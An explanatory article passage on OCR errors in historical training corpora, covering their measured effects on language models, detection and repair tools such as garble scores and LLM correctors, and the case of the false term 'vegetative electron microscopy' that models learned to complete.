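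In French, the best models overlapped by more than 80% when the comparison covered the closest 5% of the vocabulary. In German, the overlap reached 80% only when the comparison was widened to the closest 55%. Two random lists of that length would already overlap by 55%, so the German models had much less in common. The simple methods were generally less affected than the transformers, except in German.

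OCR errors clearly changed the word vectors, but Todorov and Colavizza did not test whether the models became worse at any task. Two models trained on the same clean text would also differ somewhat, but the experiment did not include such a pair as a baseline. The measure also covered only words in both vocabularies, so it left out words that OCR had damaged almost every time they occurred.

Ignat, Maillard and colleagues (2022) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*. They used OCR text for back-translation, in which a developer who has text only in Nepali, for example, machine-translates it into English and then uses the pairs to train a system to translate English into Nepali. The OCR errors are in the Nepali text that the system learns to produce.

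The researchers started with a translation model that covered 124 languages. Further training on 30,000 sentence pairs, made from OCR text of Nepali books, raised its BLEU score by about 7 points. They then took digital text in Khmer, Pashto and Tamil and inserted each language's ten most common OCR errors, at character error rates of up to 20%.

Up to an error rate of about 4%, the errors made very little difference to BLEU scores on average. Beyond that, the type of error mattered. In the experiments with 20,000 sentences, replacing characters lowered the score by about 2 points at an error rate of 10% and 6 points at 20%. Missing or extra characters lowered it by only about 2 points at 20%. These errors might have done less harm because the most common missing or extra character was a space, which leaves the letters of a word intact.

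### Why the answers differ

The Nepali experiment compared OCR text with no additional text, whereas the talkie experiment compared it with accurate transcriptions. OCR text can be far better than no additional text and still far worse than a human transcription.

Another difference is that the translation model, which had 615 million parameters, had already learned to translate, so 10,000 or 20,000 damaged sentences only adjusted it. A model trained from scratch on OCR text has nothing else to learn from. Ignat and colleagues found that replacement errors did more harm with 20,000 sentences than with 10,000, which suggests that the harm could grow with more damaged text.

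Their inserted errors were also unusually regular. The same ten errors recurred in otherwise complete sentences, while OCR of a bad scan can lose whole words or run columns together. The talkie texts may also have had error rates well above 4%, in which case the two results don't conflict.

The measures also differ. Overlap between neighbours falls whenever word vectors change, even if the change affects no task, while BLEU falls only when the translations get worse. It isn't surprising, then, that Todorov and Colavizza found large effects at error rates where a translation model still did fairly well.

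### How OCR errors could slow learning

None of these experiments isolates the reason why OCR errors slow training, so the following is a likely explanation and not a measured result.

Split tokens probably account for part of the lost efficiency. If OCR errors make a text take 1.5 times as many tokens, the model is trained on only two-thirds as much text in the same number of tokens. Split tokens alone would explain an efficiency of 30% only if the text took 3.3 times as many tokens. Ordinary OCR damage is unlikely to have so large an effect, so there are probably other causes.

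OCR errors also remove words the model could have learned from. A model can't learn the Munchkins' favourite colour from a copy of the book that leaves it out, and each "gave" misread as "guve" is one fewer example of how "gave" is used.

The errors are also spread through useful text, where each one can do harm twice. The training procedure first adjusts the model to predict the damaged word, which is mostly wasted effort because the damage is hard to predict. The damaged word then becomes part of the context for the words after it, making them harder to predict too. If every character has the same independent chance of being wrong, even a low error rate leaves few long stretches intact:

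| Character error rate | Five-letter words without an error | Stretches of 60 characters without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.2% |

Real OCR errors tend to cluster, so they usually damage fewer words than independent errors would. At the English character error rate of 7.5% in the paired corpora, independent errors would damage 32% of five-letter words, but the measured word error rate was 14.6%. A model presumably learns most from the remaining clean stretches.

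Removing every sentence with an OCR error would also remove a lot of good text, so developers try to repair the errors first. Luo and colleagues rejoin words that OCR has split at the end of a line or column, and discard only fragments with a high proportion of capitals or symbols.

The rise from 30% to 68% in the talkie experiment suggests that much of the loss came from OCR errors regular enough to fix or delete with simple patterns. Software that scores or repairs OCR text may recover some of the remaining loss.

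### Modern facts in old texts

Recognisers based on vision-language models are a more accurate alternative, but they inserted modern facts into the talkie team's old texts. Levine and colleagues don't give examples or say how often this happened.

An occasional modern detail in a book from 1900 would do little harm to most language models, but it is a serious problem for talkie. If the OCR system adds the outcome of an event to a text written before it, the model may predict that event correctly only because it saw the outcome in training. The released model does contain some information about the Second World War and the United Nations, but the team attributes this kind of leak to imperfect filtering of the corpus, so it is not evidence that OCR software added anything to the texts.

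A vision-language model predicts each token from both the image and the language patterns it has learned, mostly from modern text. When the print is faint, it relies more on those patterns. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a damaged newspaper advertisement that Tesseract, a conventional OCR program, transcribed as "Ste age Revs s may he found". A vision-language model produced "Storage-Rooms may be found", which is almost certainly right. The researchers call this a helpful hallucination and warn that the same process can cause errors.

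*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) reports that vision-language models change improbable text even when the print is clear. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested five such models and two conventional systems on Ancient Greek and Arabic editions with some characters deliberately altered. In both languages, every vision-language model's output differed more from the displayed text than either conventional system's did. Old spellings and forgotten names may be at particular risk, because they are also improbable to a model trained on modern text.

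Average error rates can hide this problem. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested OCR systems on 175 pages of microfilmed documents, mostly typewritten, from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. These are the character error rates for four of the systems:

| System | Type | Median page | Mean over all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
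| Surya-OCR | Vision-language model built for OCR | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Conventional | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen did best on a typical page, but its mean was worse than DocTR's because it failed badly on a few pages. Some vision-language models left out large parts of a document or got stuck repeating themselves, which raises the error rate. Others corrected the original's spelling, added text that was not on the page or replaced a word with a plausible one of different meaning. A wrong name or date barely affects the error rate because it changes only a few characters. Wherever a model accepted instructions, the researchers gave it a standard set that included a rule against inventing missing text.

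Even so, text from a vision-language model can be better for training overall. *olmOCR* (2025) describes a test in which researchers extracted text from the same academic PDFs with either olmOCR, which uses a vision-language model, or Grobid, an older tool. They then trained a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens of one version or the other. Benchmark scores were 1.3 percentage points higher on average with the olmOCR version. The benchmarks weren't designed to detect invented details, and academic PDFs are usually much easier to read than old newspapers.

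The talkie team plans to transcribe its corpus again with its own "vintage" OCR system. Judging by its name, the system is trained on little or no modern text. That should make it less likely to insert modern text, though it could still produce made-up text that is plausible for 1900.

The effects of different OCR errors can now be compared directly on historical text. Cargnelutti and colleagues ran both Tesseract and a vision-language model on nearly 1.5 million newspaper scans from 1795 to 1930 and released both versions. The vision-language model produced 16.3 billion tokens and Tesseract 14.7 billion. Training one model on each version would show which kind of OCR error harms training more, but measuring how far either version falls short of clean text would require human transcriptions.

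## Finding and repairing OCR errors in scanned collections

Human transcriptions exist for only a tiny part of what libraries have scanned, so most developers have to judge OCR text without a correct version to compare it with. They look for signs of damage in the text itself, then delete the worst parts, run newer OCR on the page images, or have a language model correct the text. The gain can be large. In the talkie experiment, cleaning the text with simple search patterns more than doubled learning efficiency. But most of these methods look for text that seems wrong, so they can miss a lot of OCR damage that looks like normal text.

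### Character rules for Polish print

Most of the 3.1 billion words in *Wieszcz-XIX*, the collection of Polish texts from before 1918, are OCR text of old periodicals. The developer counted a word as suspicious if it met any of four conditions:

- it has a stray symbol inside it
- it has a digit attached to a letter
- it has a capital straight after a lower-case letter
- it has at least four letters and no vowel

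The rules flagged 56.9 million of the 3.11 billion words in the scans (1.83%) as suspicious. Because they also flag some correct words, the developer ran them on 23.4 million words of transcribed literature, which has no OCR errors. They flagged 0.26% of those words. Subtracting this rate leaves an estimated 1.57% of the scanned words, or about 49 million, that are actually corrupted.

The subtraction assumes that correct words break the rules equally often in both sources. Newspapers have more prices and abbreviations than novels, so their false alarm rate could be higher. If it were twice as high, the estimate would fall to 1.31%. The 0.26% is also an average over documents that vary widely. The typical transcribed document has no suspicious words, but in one document 77% of the words are suspicious. These uncertainties don't change the result much, since words that are both flagged and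 corrupt can't make up more than 1.83% of all words.

Errors that the rules miss are a bigger problem. None of the four rules flags anything in "The doclor guve Reid a pre scription." To measure the actual error rate, the developer tried to correct twenty passages of about 400 characters by hand and succeeded with eleven. Those eleven had a character error rate of 0.68% and a word error rate of 4.71%. If each wrongly split or joined word is counted once instead of twice, about 26 of the 658 words are damaged, or 4%, which is two and a half times the estimate from the rules. The sample is tiny, so the true ratio could be quite different.

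The other nine passages were beyond repair. Some had two columns interleaved line by line, and others had a piece of a neighbouring article in the middle or a clause that broke off mid-word. The low character error rate therefore applies only to text that was still readable. Even there, the true rate may be higher, because the developer corrected the passages from context, without the page images, and could have accepted a wrong word that made sense.

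### Deleting lines instead of documents

Most documents in the Polish scans are only lightly damaged. The median document has 1.59% suspicious words, nine in ten have no more than 3.30%, and the worst has 20.89%. Removing every document above 3% would discard 13.3% of the scanned text, nearly all of it usable, since a document with 3.3% suspicious words has about 29 unflagged words for each flagged one.

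The pipeline removes single lines instead. It drops a line of four or more words if fewer than 55% of those words are made up only of letters. This removed 9.9% of lines and 12.3% of the text, but the deleted lines held 52% of all the digits in the collection, many of them in tables and price lists. The rule also does not detect interleaved columns, where every line passes and only the order is wrong.

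The errors are thinly spread partly because the developer had rejected files in which letters made up less than 60% of the characters before measuring. That filter removed about a tenth of the raw download, including failed scans. Discarding a whole document makes sense when the scan has failed completely, but not when a readable newspaper has an error every few lines.

### A garble score for Tamil

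The developers of *Agaram 2.5B* wanted one number for each document. Their garble score is

unknown words + short fragments + 2 × invalid spellings

with each term expressed as a share of the document's Tamil words. A word is unknown if it appears fewer than three times in 400,000 clean web documents. A document with 20% unknown words, 5% fragments and 6% invalid spellings scores 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.37. The developers labelled documents damaged from 0.35 and garbled from 0.45.

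They then read 20 flagged and 20 unflagged documents to see whether the labels were right.

| Documents read | Number | Garbled | Damaged but readable | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.45 or more | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Score from 0.35 to 0.45 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Unflagged web pages | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Unflagged OCR documents | 10 | 3 | 7 damaged or clean | |

At the lower threshold, 12 of the 20 flagged documents were garbled. The higher threshold, which the developers used for books and scans, would keep seven more readable documents in this sample, but also four more garbled ones. No threshold would catch the three unflagged scans with interleaved columns, because each word in them is a normal Tamil word.

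The formula also can't distinguish old words from corrupted ones, which is why it flagged 29% of the classical collection. It would classify even a perfect transcription as damaged if 36% of the words were missing from the modern web.

The developers had learned to check rejections by hand while building an earlier model. One rule in that model's OCR filter caused about half of all rejections, and when people read 41 of the rejected passages, 37 were usable. When most passages are clean, a rule can reject mostly clean text even if it rarely flags a clean passage, which is why this one had seemed safe. Suppose 950 of 1,000 passages are clean, and a rule flags 2% of the clean ones and 4% of the garbled ones. It flags 19 clean passages and 2 garbled ones, so about 90% of its rejections are mistakes.

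### A fast score and a slower tagger

Langlais and colleagues built two OCR error detectors for the scanned books and newspapers in Common Corpus. The faster one, OCRoscope, relies on the fact that language identifiers recognise a long French text even if it is full of errors, but often fail on a few damaged words. It identifies the language of the whole document and then of every run of seven consecutive words. The quality score is the share of runs whose language matches the document's.

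The language identifier easily recognised a badly scanned French newspaper report from 1793 as French when given the whole text. It failed on 41% of the separate runs of the text, including "n k M p v riote Thorild", so the report's quality score was 59%. The developers deliberately used an older identifier because newer, more accurate ones work better on short damaged text, which makes their results less useful for measuring its quality.

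A run of words with one misspelling usually still looks French, so OCRoscope is less accurate on lightly damaged documents. A French book with long Latin quotations would presumably also score lower than it should.

OCRerrcr, the slower tool, is a 400-million-parameter language model that marks individual errors. It was trained on about 1,000 documents in which people had labelled the errors. In a sentence from an old English book, it marked "cer" (for "her"), "irom" and "tho". Because it locates each error, a developer can count errors more precisely or send only the damaged passages for correction.

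Langlais and colleagues describe OCRerrcr as more precise, especially where errors are few, but they give no accuracy figures in their account of the tools. A model of this size needs roughly 800 million arithmetic operations per token, so tagging a trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10^20 operations, slightly more than the roughly 7 × 10^20 used to pretrain Agaram 2.5B. A sensible compromise is to run the fast score on everything and the tagger only on documents whose treatment is in doubt.

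### Cleaning a million library books

Much page damage does not involve misread letters. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, cleaned the OCR text of 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library without running OCR again or correcting individual misreadings. The collection is particularly important for historical models because it supplied nearly all the training text for Luo and colleagues' 1913 model and some of the training text for talkie.

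The main steps were:

1. Standardise the encoding, so that "é" is always stored the same way.
2. Remove pages that someone had scanned twice, nearly 2 million in all.
3. Separate title pages, indexes and bibliographies from the main text.
4. Rejoin words that the printer had hyphenated at the end of a line.
5. Remove running headers and footers (273 million lines) and page numbers (434 million).
6. Divide the text into sentences and then into paragraphs by topic.
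7. Mark paragraphs that appear elsewhere in the collection, and score each paragraph by how predictable it is.

When a line ends in a hyphen or dash, the software must choose whether to join the two parts into one word ("informa-" and "tion"), keep the hyphen ("mother-in-" and "law"), or keep the dash and add a space after it. It compares these options using statistics on short sequences of characters, half from other books in the language and half from the book itself. The book's own statistics help with names and technical terms. The software joined the parts into one word in about 89% of cases, or 2.3 billion times. If its choices were right, always joining them would have caused about 290 million mistakes.

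Simple rules can fail badly on unusual books. The software treats a short numeric line near the top or bottom of a page as a page number. It removed an average of 8.7 such lines per page from *The American Ready Reckoner*, a book of multiplication tables, because the OCR had put every table cell on its own line.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues computed the predictability score by using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to measure the bits per byte of 1.4 billion paragraphs. Most of the highest-scoring paragraphs were garbled OCR. The lowest-scoring, at 0.03, was a patent index column that repeated "General Electric Company", which is no more useful to a model than garbled text. The typical book's score also fell with publication date, from about 2.5 bits per byte in the seventeenth century to about 1.0 by the mid-twentieth, partly because older language is less familiar to the model and partly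 because older books probably have worse OCR.

A single cut-off for the whole collection would therefore remove a lot of good text from old books. The filtered version instead keeps paragraphs whose scores fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles for their book. This is fairer to old books, but it removes about a fifth of the scored paragraphs even from a book without errors, and it keeps most of a badly corrupted book. The full version includes the scores as labels, so users can set their own limits.

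Lowry-Duda and colleagues measured the improvement by scoring how efficiently a tokeniser encodes the text, based on how close it comes to 1.25 tokens per word. Broken words usually lower this score. It rose from 80.4 for the original OCR to 86.6 for the improved text.

Most of that gain came from an earlier release, in which the library project cleaned books in the five largest languages. Weighting the published scores by the number of volumes gives the earlier release about 85.5, so the new steps added about one point overall. They added four points for books in other languages, which the earlier release had not cleaned. Some of this gain may come from leaving out indexes and title pages rather than repairing text. The score also can't replace training models on both versions, as the talkie team did with its cleaned text.

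### Embedded text or fresh OCR

When the page images are available, a developer can run better OCR software on them. Many PDFs also contain a hidden text layer, which complicates the decision to rerun OCR. The layer usually holds the exact characters if the PDF was exported from a word processor, but in a scan it may be old OCR output or may not exist. In one set of 8,053 PDFs that Agaram's developers checked, 2,633 had a clean Tamil text layer and 5,006 needed OCR.

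Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a collection of about 3 trillion tokens from PDFs in Common Crawl. The team turned to PDFs after nearly exhausting the archive's HTML pages. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on an Italian language model, explains that the FinePDFs pipeline uses a classifier built from many small decision trees to choose between two programs for each document. Docling extracts embedded text, and RolmOCR, which needs expensive graphics processors, reads pages that are only images.

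Scans with a poor text layer from old software are the hard case, because that text takes almost no compute to extract but fresh OCR might be much better. FinePDFs has a separate filter for bad extraction. According to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-OCR-Quality classifier (English)*, a smaller model learned from 1.3 million quality labels generated by Qwen3-235B, a large language model. Qwen3-235B takes text but not images as input, so its labels could reflect how well the extracted text read but not whether it matched the PDF.

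*olmOCR* gives a vision-language model an image of the page and, where the PDF has embedded text, pieces of that text with their positions. The text helps the model reproduce exact characters, and the image helps it follow the reading order. For a scan without a text layer, the model has to rely on the image and the language patterns it learned in training.

Ai2, the research institute that built olmOCR, trained its own 7-billion-parameter model because the best commercial ones were expensive. GPT-4o cost over $6,240 per million pages, so processing the 386 million pages of the Harvard collection would have cost more than $2.4 million. Ai2 had 11 researchers compare olmOCR's output with that of three other tools, and they preferred olmOCR's in 59% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the tool. These results are better evidence of layout and readability than of accuracy, because people can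 easily prefer a page that reads well without noticing that one name is wrong.

olmOCR's 1.3-point gain over Grobid on academic papers is still the strongest evidence that extracting the text again is worthwhile, though the benefit for old scans could be much larger or smaller.

Agaram's developers tested an OCR service run by the Indian company Sarvam on 25 pages from damaged library scans. The new text had an average garble score of 0.23, against 0.91 for the text they already had. They then paid for new OCR of 358 damaged books. The drop is so large that the new text is almost certainly better. But the developers had no reference text to check against, and the garble score would be just as low if the software had written fluent Tamil that wasn't on the page. The service also added descriptions of pictures, which the developers had to delete.

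Newer software can also fail in ways that waste computing time or are hard to notice. Another OCR model in the Agaram project got stuck repeating itself, mostly on worksheets, so 12% of pages used about 70% of the computing time. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which describes training data made from technical reports, found extraction problems on 291 of 7,525 pages (3.9%) with a recent model. Comparing page counts before and after extraction is a useful check, because a missing page leaves no odd characters for a filter to detect.

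### Correction by language models

If the page images are unavailable or re-scanning costs too much, a language model can try to repair the text from context. In *Scrambled text*, Bourne (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this on artificial examples. GPT-4o wrote 11,000 pieces in the style of nineteenth-century newspapers and books. A program then went through them character by character, keeping, deleting or replacing each one, or adding others after it. The probabilities came from real newspaper OCR, so that common misreadings were also common in the training examples.

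Bourne tested the models on 91 real articles with a median character error rate of 17%. The ten best models cut character errors by 21% and word errors by 55% compared with the OCR text. The 55% reduction in character errors reported in the abstract is relative to Llama's corrections before training. Those had a median error rate of about 31%, so the untrained model had made the typical article worse.

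Character errors probably fell less than word errors because the model guessed some words wrong. If it replaces a garbled word with the wrong real word, the word error rate stays the same, but the new word may share fewer letters with the correct word than the garbled one did.

The amount of damage mattered a lot. In the cleaner half of the articles, the median character error rate was 6%, and models trained on light damage did best. In the other half it was 61%, which leaves a model little to work from. Bourne warns that a model may "correct" such text into something with a different meaning, and suggests excluding heavily damaged texts. Larger models do better. Claude Opus, the strongest model in the comparison, reached a character error rate of 7% on these articles, and current models are probably better.

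A model that corrects OCR text can lower the error rate while adding fluent errors of its own. Suppose a text of 1,000 words has 50 wrong words, and a model fixes 40 of them but also changes 1% of the 950 correct words to something plausible. The text now has about 20 wrong words, but half of them are new and look normal. A developer training a general language model would probably accept that, but a historian might not if the new errors could be in the names and dates they are looking for.

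Langlais and colleagues built a similar corrector, OCRonos, also from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They describe it as generally faithful but say it can act as a rewriting tool on badly damaged text. In one of their examples, the damaged text ends "through are insurance program", which OCRonos changed to "through the insurance program". That repair is reasonable, but "our" would also have fitted, and a corrector may have little evidence for choosing between such options. Keeping the original OCR next to the corrected version would at least let someone check or undo these changes.

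### Errors that text alone cannot reveal

The table shows roughly what each kind of check can find. The language model here is given the text in context but not the page image.

| Error | Character rules | Word list | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doc1or" for "doctor" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "doclor" for "doctor" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "gave read" for "gave Reid" | No | No | Usually |
| Interleaved columns | No | No | Often, but it may be unable to restore the order |
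| A missing sentence | No | No | Only if it leaves a gap in the sense |
| "1839" for "1889" | No | No | Only if the context rules out 1839 |
| An invented sentence that fits | No | No | No |

Better models can improve the middle rows, but no method that uses only the OCR text can always recover the original. Suppose one page reads "Reid died in 1839" and another reads "Reid died in 1889", and OCR turns both into "Reid died in 1839". The method receives the same input both times and has to give the same answer, so it must be wrong about one of the pages.

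Outside knowledge sometimes reveals an OCR error. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, a check for modern material found the year 1989 in a nineteenth-century encyclopedia, where the OCR had misread 1289. The error was obvious only because the date was impossible, and a misreading such as 1239 would have gone unnoticed. Likewise, when text from two columns joins into a plausible phrase, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", a language model may treat the phrase as a technical term.

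Finding OCR errors requires a second source of evidence. The page image is the best one. A second OCR system can show where to look, since two systems that work differently are less likely to make the same mistake. Another copy of the text would also help. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found 49 million groups of near-identical paragraphs that appear in more than one book, many of them presumably from reprints with their own scans. They marked these paragraphs as duplicates, which developers usually delete, but the differences between copies could show where the OCR went wrong.

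## Vegetative electron microscopy: a false term that models repeat

A scanning electron microscope makes an image by moving a beam of electrons across a sample, but there is no such thing as a vegetative electron microscope. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) counted 22 papers on Google Scholar that contain the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" and found that several well-known language models would complete text with it. They trace the phrase to badly scanned articles from the 1950s and call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. The evidence that the phrase reached the models this way is mostly indirect, and a translation error better explains why it appears in the papers.

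A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym first pointed out the phrase in a November 2022 comment on PubPeer, a site where people discuss published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, then searched Google Scholar and found more cases, most of them in papers with authors from Iran. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* made the story widely known in February 2025.

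### Two possible origins

Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. The words "the vegetative cell wall" appear in the left column (a vegetative bacterium is one that is growing, not dormant as a spore), and "electron microscopy" appears directly opposite in the right column. OCR software that merged the columns would join "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues attribute the phrase to column errors in two 1950s articles in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

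A Google search for the phrase brings up the 1959 article, according to Retraction Watch, although the phrase never appears on the printed page. Google's copy of the text therefore probably has the columns merged. But a merged scan doesn't explain why Iranian researchers would start using the phrase some sixty years later.

A translation error explains why the term appears in Iranian papers. The Persian words for "scanning" (روبشی) and "vegetative" (رویشی) differ by a single dot, so an author could easily type the wrong one, or a translator could misread it. The earliest uses that Snoswell and colleagues mention are in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019.

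The way authors use the phrase also supports this explanation. A commenter on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the language blog Languagehat, noticed that many of the papers follow the phrase with "(SEM)", the abbreviation for scanning electron microscope. One paper names the microscope model, a Philips XL-30. These authors almost certainly used an ordinary scanning electron microscope and gave it the wrong English name.

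The two errors could have happened independently, with the column error putting the phrase online first and the translation error putting it into new papers. Another Languagehat reader suggested that a translator who doubted the phrase might have searched for it, found the 1959 article and decided it was a real term, which would link the two errors. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

Magazinov's theory was that a language model had learned the phrase from the 1959 article and written it into papers that others then plagiarised. The dates count against this as the original cause, since GPT-3, the earliest model known to complete text with the phrase, came out in 2020, after the first two Iranian papers. Language models could still have helped the phrase spread later.

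### How publishers responded

The chemist spotted the phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. The paper matched an advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship for sale. Springer Nature retracted it in 2024, citing concerns about a group of articles that included compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. MDPI, another publisher, corrected a different paper by changing "vegetative" to "scanning".

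When "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in a 2024 review article, Elsevier at first defended it. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor considered it a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". This is hard to believe, because the sentence containing the phrase is about cellulose made by bacteria. That sentence also summarises an earlier study that, according to a Languagehat reader, used scanning electron microscopy. Elsevier later issued a correction.

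The phrase in any of the 22 papers could have come from a mistranslation, an earlier paper or a chatbot, and the published text usually doesn't show which. The 22 papers therefore can't be counted as 22 cases of a model repeating a training error.

### The completion tests

To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers and checked whether the models completed them with the phrase or with something sensible. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, which includes an interview with Witzenberger, reports that the snippets came from the 1950s articles.

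| Model | Release | Completed the text with the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | No |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Yes, consistently |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022–2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | Yes |

In the one example the team shows in detail, the 17 most likely completions from GPT-3.5 all used the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction.

The team then compared what the developers had disclosed about their training data. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, and GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-3 was the first of the three to be trained on Common Crawl, which OpenAI lists as training data in its paper on the model. Snoswell and colleagues concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

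### Weak points in the argument for Common Crawl

The tests do not prove Magazinov's theory, although Freethink writes that the team has "seemingly proven" it. Besides its use of Common Crawl, GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in having over 100 times as many parameters, and larger models memorize more of the rare text they train on. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two collections of books that it has never described in detail. BERT's result adds little evidence because BERT was built to fill in missing words, not to continue a passage.

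The date is also uncertain because the article doesn't say which version of GPT-3 the team tested. OpenAI shut down the original models in January 2024, a year before the phrase attracted wide attention. A later version could have had newer training data, including more of the papers that use the phrase.

Even if Common Crawl is the source, GPT-3 need not have learned the phrase from an old scan. The Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 were probably online in time, and journals usually put English abstracts on ordinary web pages. Scanned articles tend to be PDFs, which developers of web datasets mostly ignored until recently. The Iranian abstracts may therefore have entered the training data more easily than the 1950s articles. If the models learned the phrase from those abstracts, they learned a translation error rather than an OCR error.

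If the snippet from the 1950s article ended with the word "vegetative", a model could have supplied "electron microscopy" after learning the phrase anywhere, so the completion wouldn't show that it had seen the article. Snoswell and colleagues don't publish a full list of prompts or report what the models wrote after the phrase. A model that had memorised the merged scan should continue with the next words in the scan, which would make no sense as a sentence, whereas one that had learned the phrase from an Iranian abstract would be more likely to continue with ordinary laboratory prose.

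More generally, it is risky to infer from a completion that one particular document was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples built from a short text about tokenisers, each with some of the text's tokens missing. The model could then reproduce parts of the original, although no example contained it intact. A three-word phrase made of common scientific words should be easier still to assemble from pieces.

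The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are the least informative about the phrase's origin because these models came out late enough that they could have learned it from newer papers, the PubPeer comments or a 2023 article in the Spanish newspaper *El País*. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems. Its appearance in successive models is consistent with that, but each model may have learned it again from a growing number of pages.

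### Evidence that would settle the question

Outsiders can't search the training sets of GPT-3 or Claude, but they can search similar public ones. Ai2's *WIMBD* project has indexed several large corpora, including C4 and OpenWebText, and gives researchers access on request. C4 comes from Common Crawl and predates GPT-3, while OpenWebText is a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data. Finding the phrase in C4 but not in OpenWebText would support the team's argument, and the matching pages would show whether the phrase came from the scans or the Iranian papers. Not finding it in C4 would be less conclusive, because OpenAI used other snapshots and filters.

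Search on this scale is difficult but now possible. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Kucherenko and colleagues (2025) describe a full-text search system for training data. They built it because even fully open datasets are too big for most researchers to inspect.

A search can show that a model could have learned the phrase from a page, but not that it did. Testing that would require training two models on the same text, except that one model's text would leave out the pages with the phrase, and giving both the same prompts. Adding the phrase to a clean corpus 1, 10 or 100 times would show how many examples a model needs to learn it.

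*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers trained five translation models on 160,000 German-English sentence pairs and used a set of 21 mismatched pairs to create different patterns of bad training data. Some patterns led to fluent translations unrelated to the source sentence, and others led to repetitive output. The researchers also counted how many of the false translations exactly matched a sentence in the training data. Specific errors in training text can therefore cause specific errors in output, at least in small translation models.

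Nobody seems to have published a corpus search or a controlled training experiment for "vegetative electron microscopy". The closest work is probably *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), which searches public datasets for mistakes in European Union laws, internet standards and scientific papers that the responsible institutions have since corrected or retracted. It also tests what models answer about the corrected passages. Such errors persist partly because a correction doesn't change copies that a dataset already holds, which also applies to the corrected papers from MDPI and Elsevier.

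### Learning a phrase from a few examples

A language model can produce a rare phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy" because its predictions depend heavily on the words just before it. A Languagehat reader doubted that a model would produce the phrase at all, since models favour common phrases over one-offs. The objection is reasonable but overlooks this dependence on context.

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 sentences that begin "We examined the samples by". Of these, 20,000 continue with "scanning electron microscopy", 10 continue with "vegetative electron microscopy", and the rest name other methods. A model that matched these frequencies would behave very differently depending on where the prompt stopped:

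| Prompt | Next word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| We examined the samples by | scanning | 20% |
| We examined the samples by | vegetative | 0.01% |
| We examined the samples by vegetative | electron | 100% |

If the model wrote the sentence itself, it would use the false term about once in 10,000 attempts. But once "vegetative" appears, the model will almost certainly complete the false term, because no correct sentence has that word there. A long snippet from an obscure article can have the same effect, because very little other text matches it.

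Far more pages contradict a false statement about a familiar subject. If a million pages give Paris as the capital of France and 10 give Copenhagen, the same model would produce Copenhagen about once in 100,000 attempts, however much of the sentence the prompt supplied. By contrast, probably no page explained until 2022 that vegetative electron microscopy doesn't exist.

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is unusually easy for a model to learn, even though real models don't store a table of counts and may not retain a phrase that appears only a few times in their training data. Any large model already gives "microscopy" a high probability after "electron", so it only has to learn that "electron" can follow "vegetative" in a description of laboratory methods.

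The table also shows why a completion test can exaggerate the practical problem. A model that reliably completes the phrase when prompted may still almost never use it when helping someone write a paper. Snoswell and colleagues did not measure how often models produce the phrase unprompted.

### Newer models and similar terms

There seem to be no published tests of the phrase on models released in 2026. Their training data probably includes news stories about it, so they may well be able to explain the mistake when asked. They could still complete an old snippet with the phrase, because that is a different task. Post-training may also help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can repeat factual errors from their training text, and that post-training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions. It is less likely to address an obscure laboratory term.

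Snoswell and colleagues point out that if developers filtered out every page containing the phrase, they would also lose the articles that explain the error. Those articles are the main source of the competing text that was missing before. Filtering also works only for errors that someone has already found.

No other false term seems to have been traced, as this one has, from a digitisation or translation error to the output of several models. The most similar terms are "tortured phrases", which appear when authors use software to swap words for synonyms to evade plagiarism checks. Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuths use ‘tortured phrases’ to find research fraud* (2022) lists "uncooked records" and "kidney disappointment", presumably for "raw data" and "kidney failure", and describes a conference paper that mentioned "Glove Romney". Models have probably trained on many papers with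 such phrases, but it is unclear whether they have learned to repeat any.

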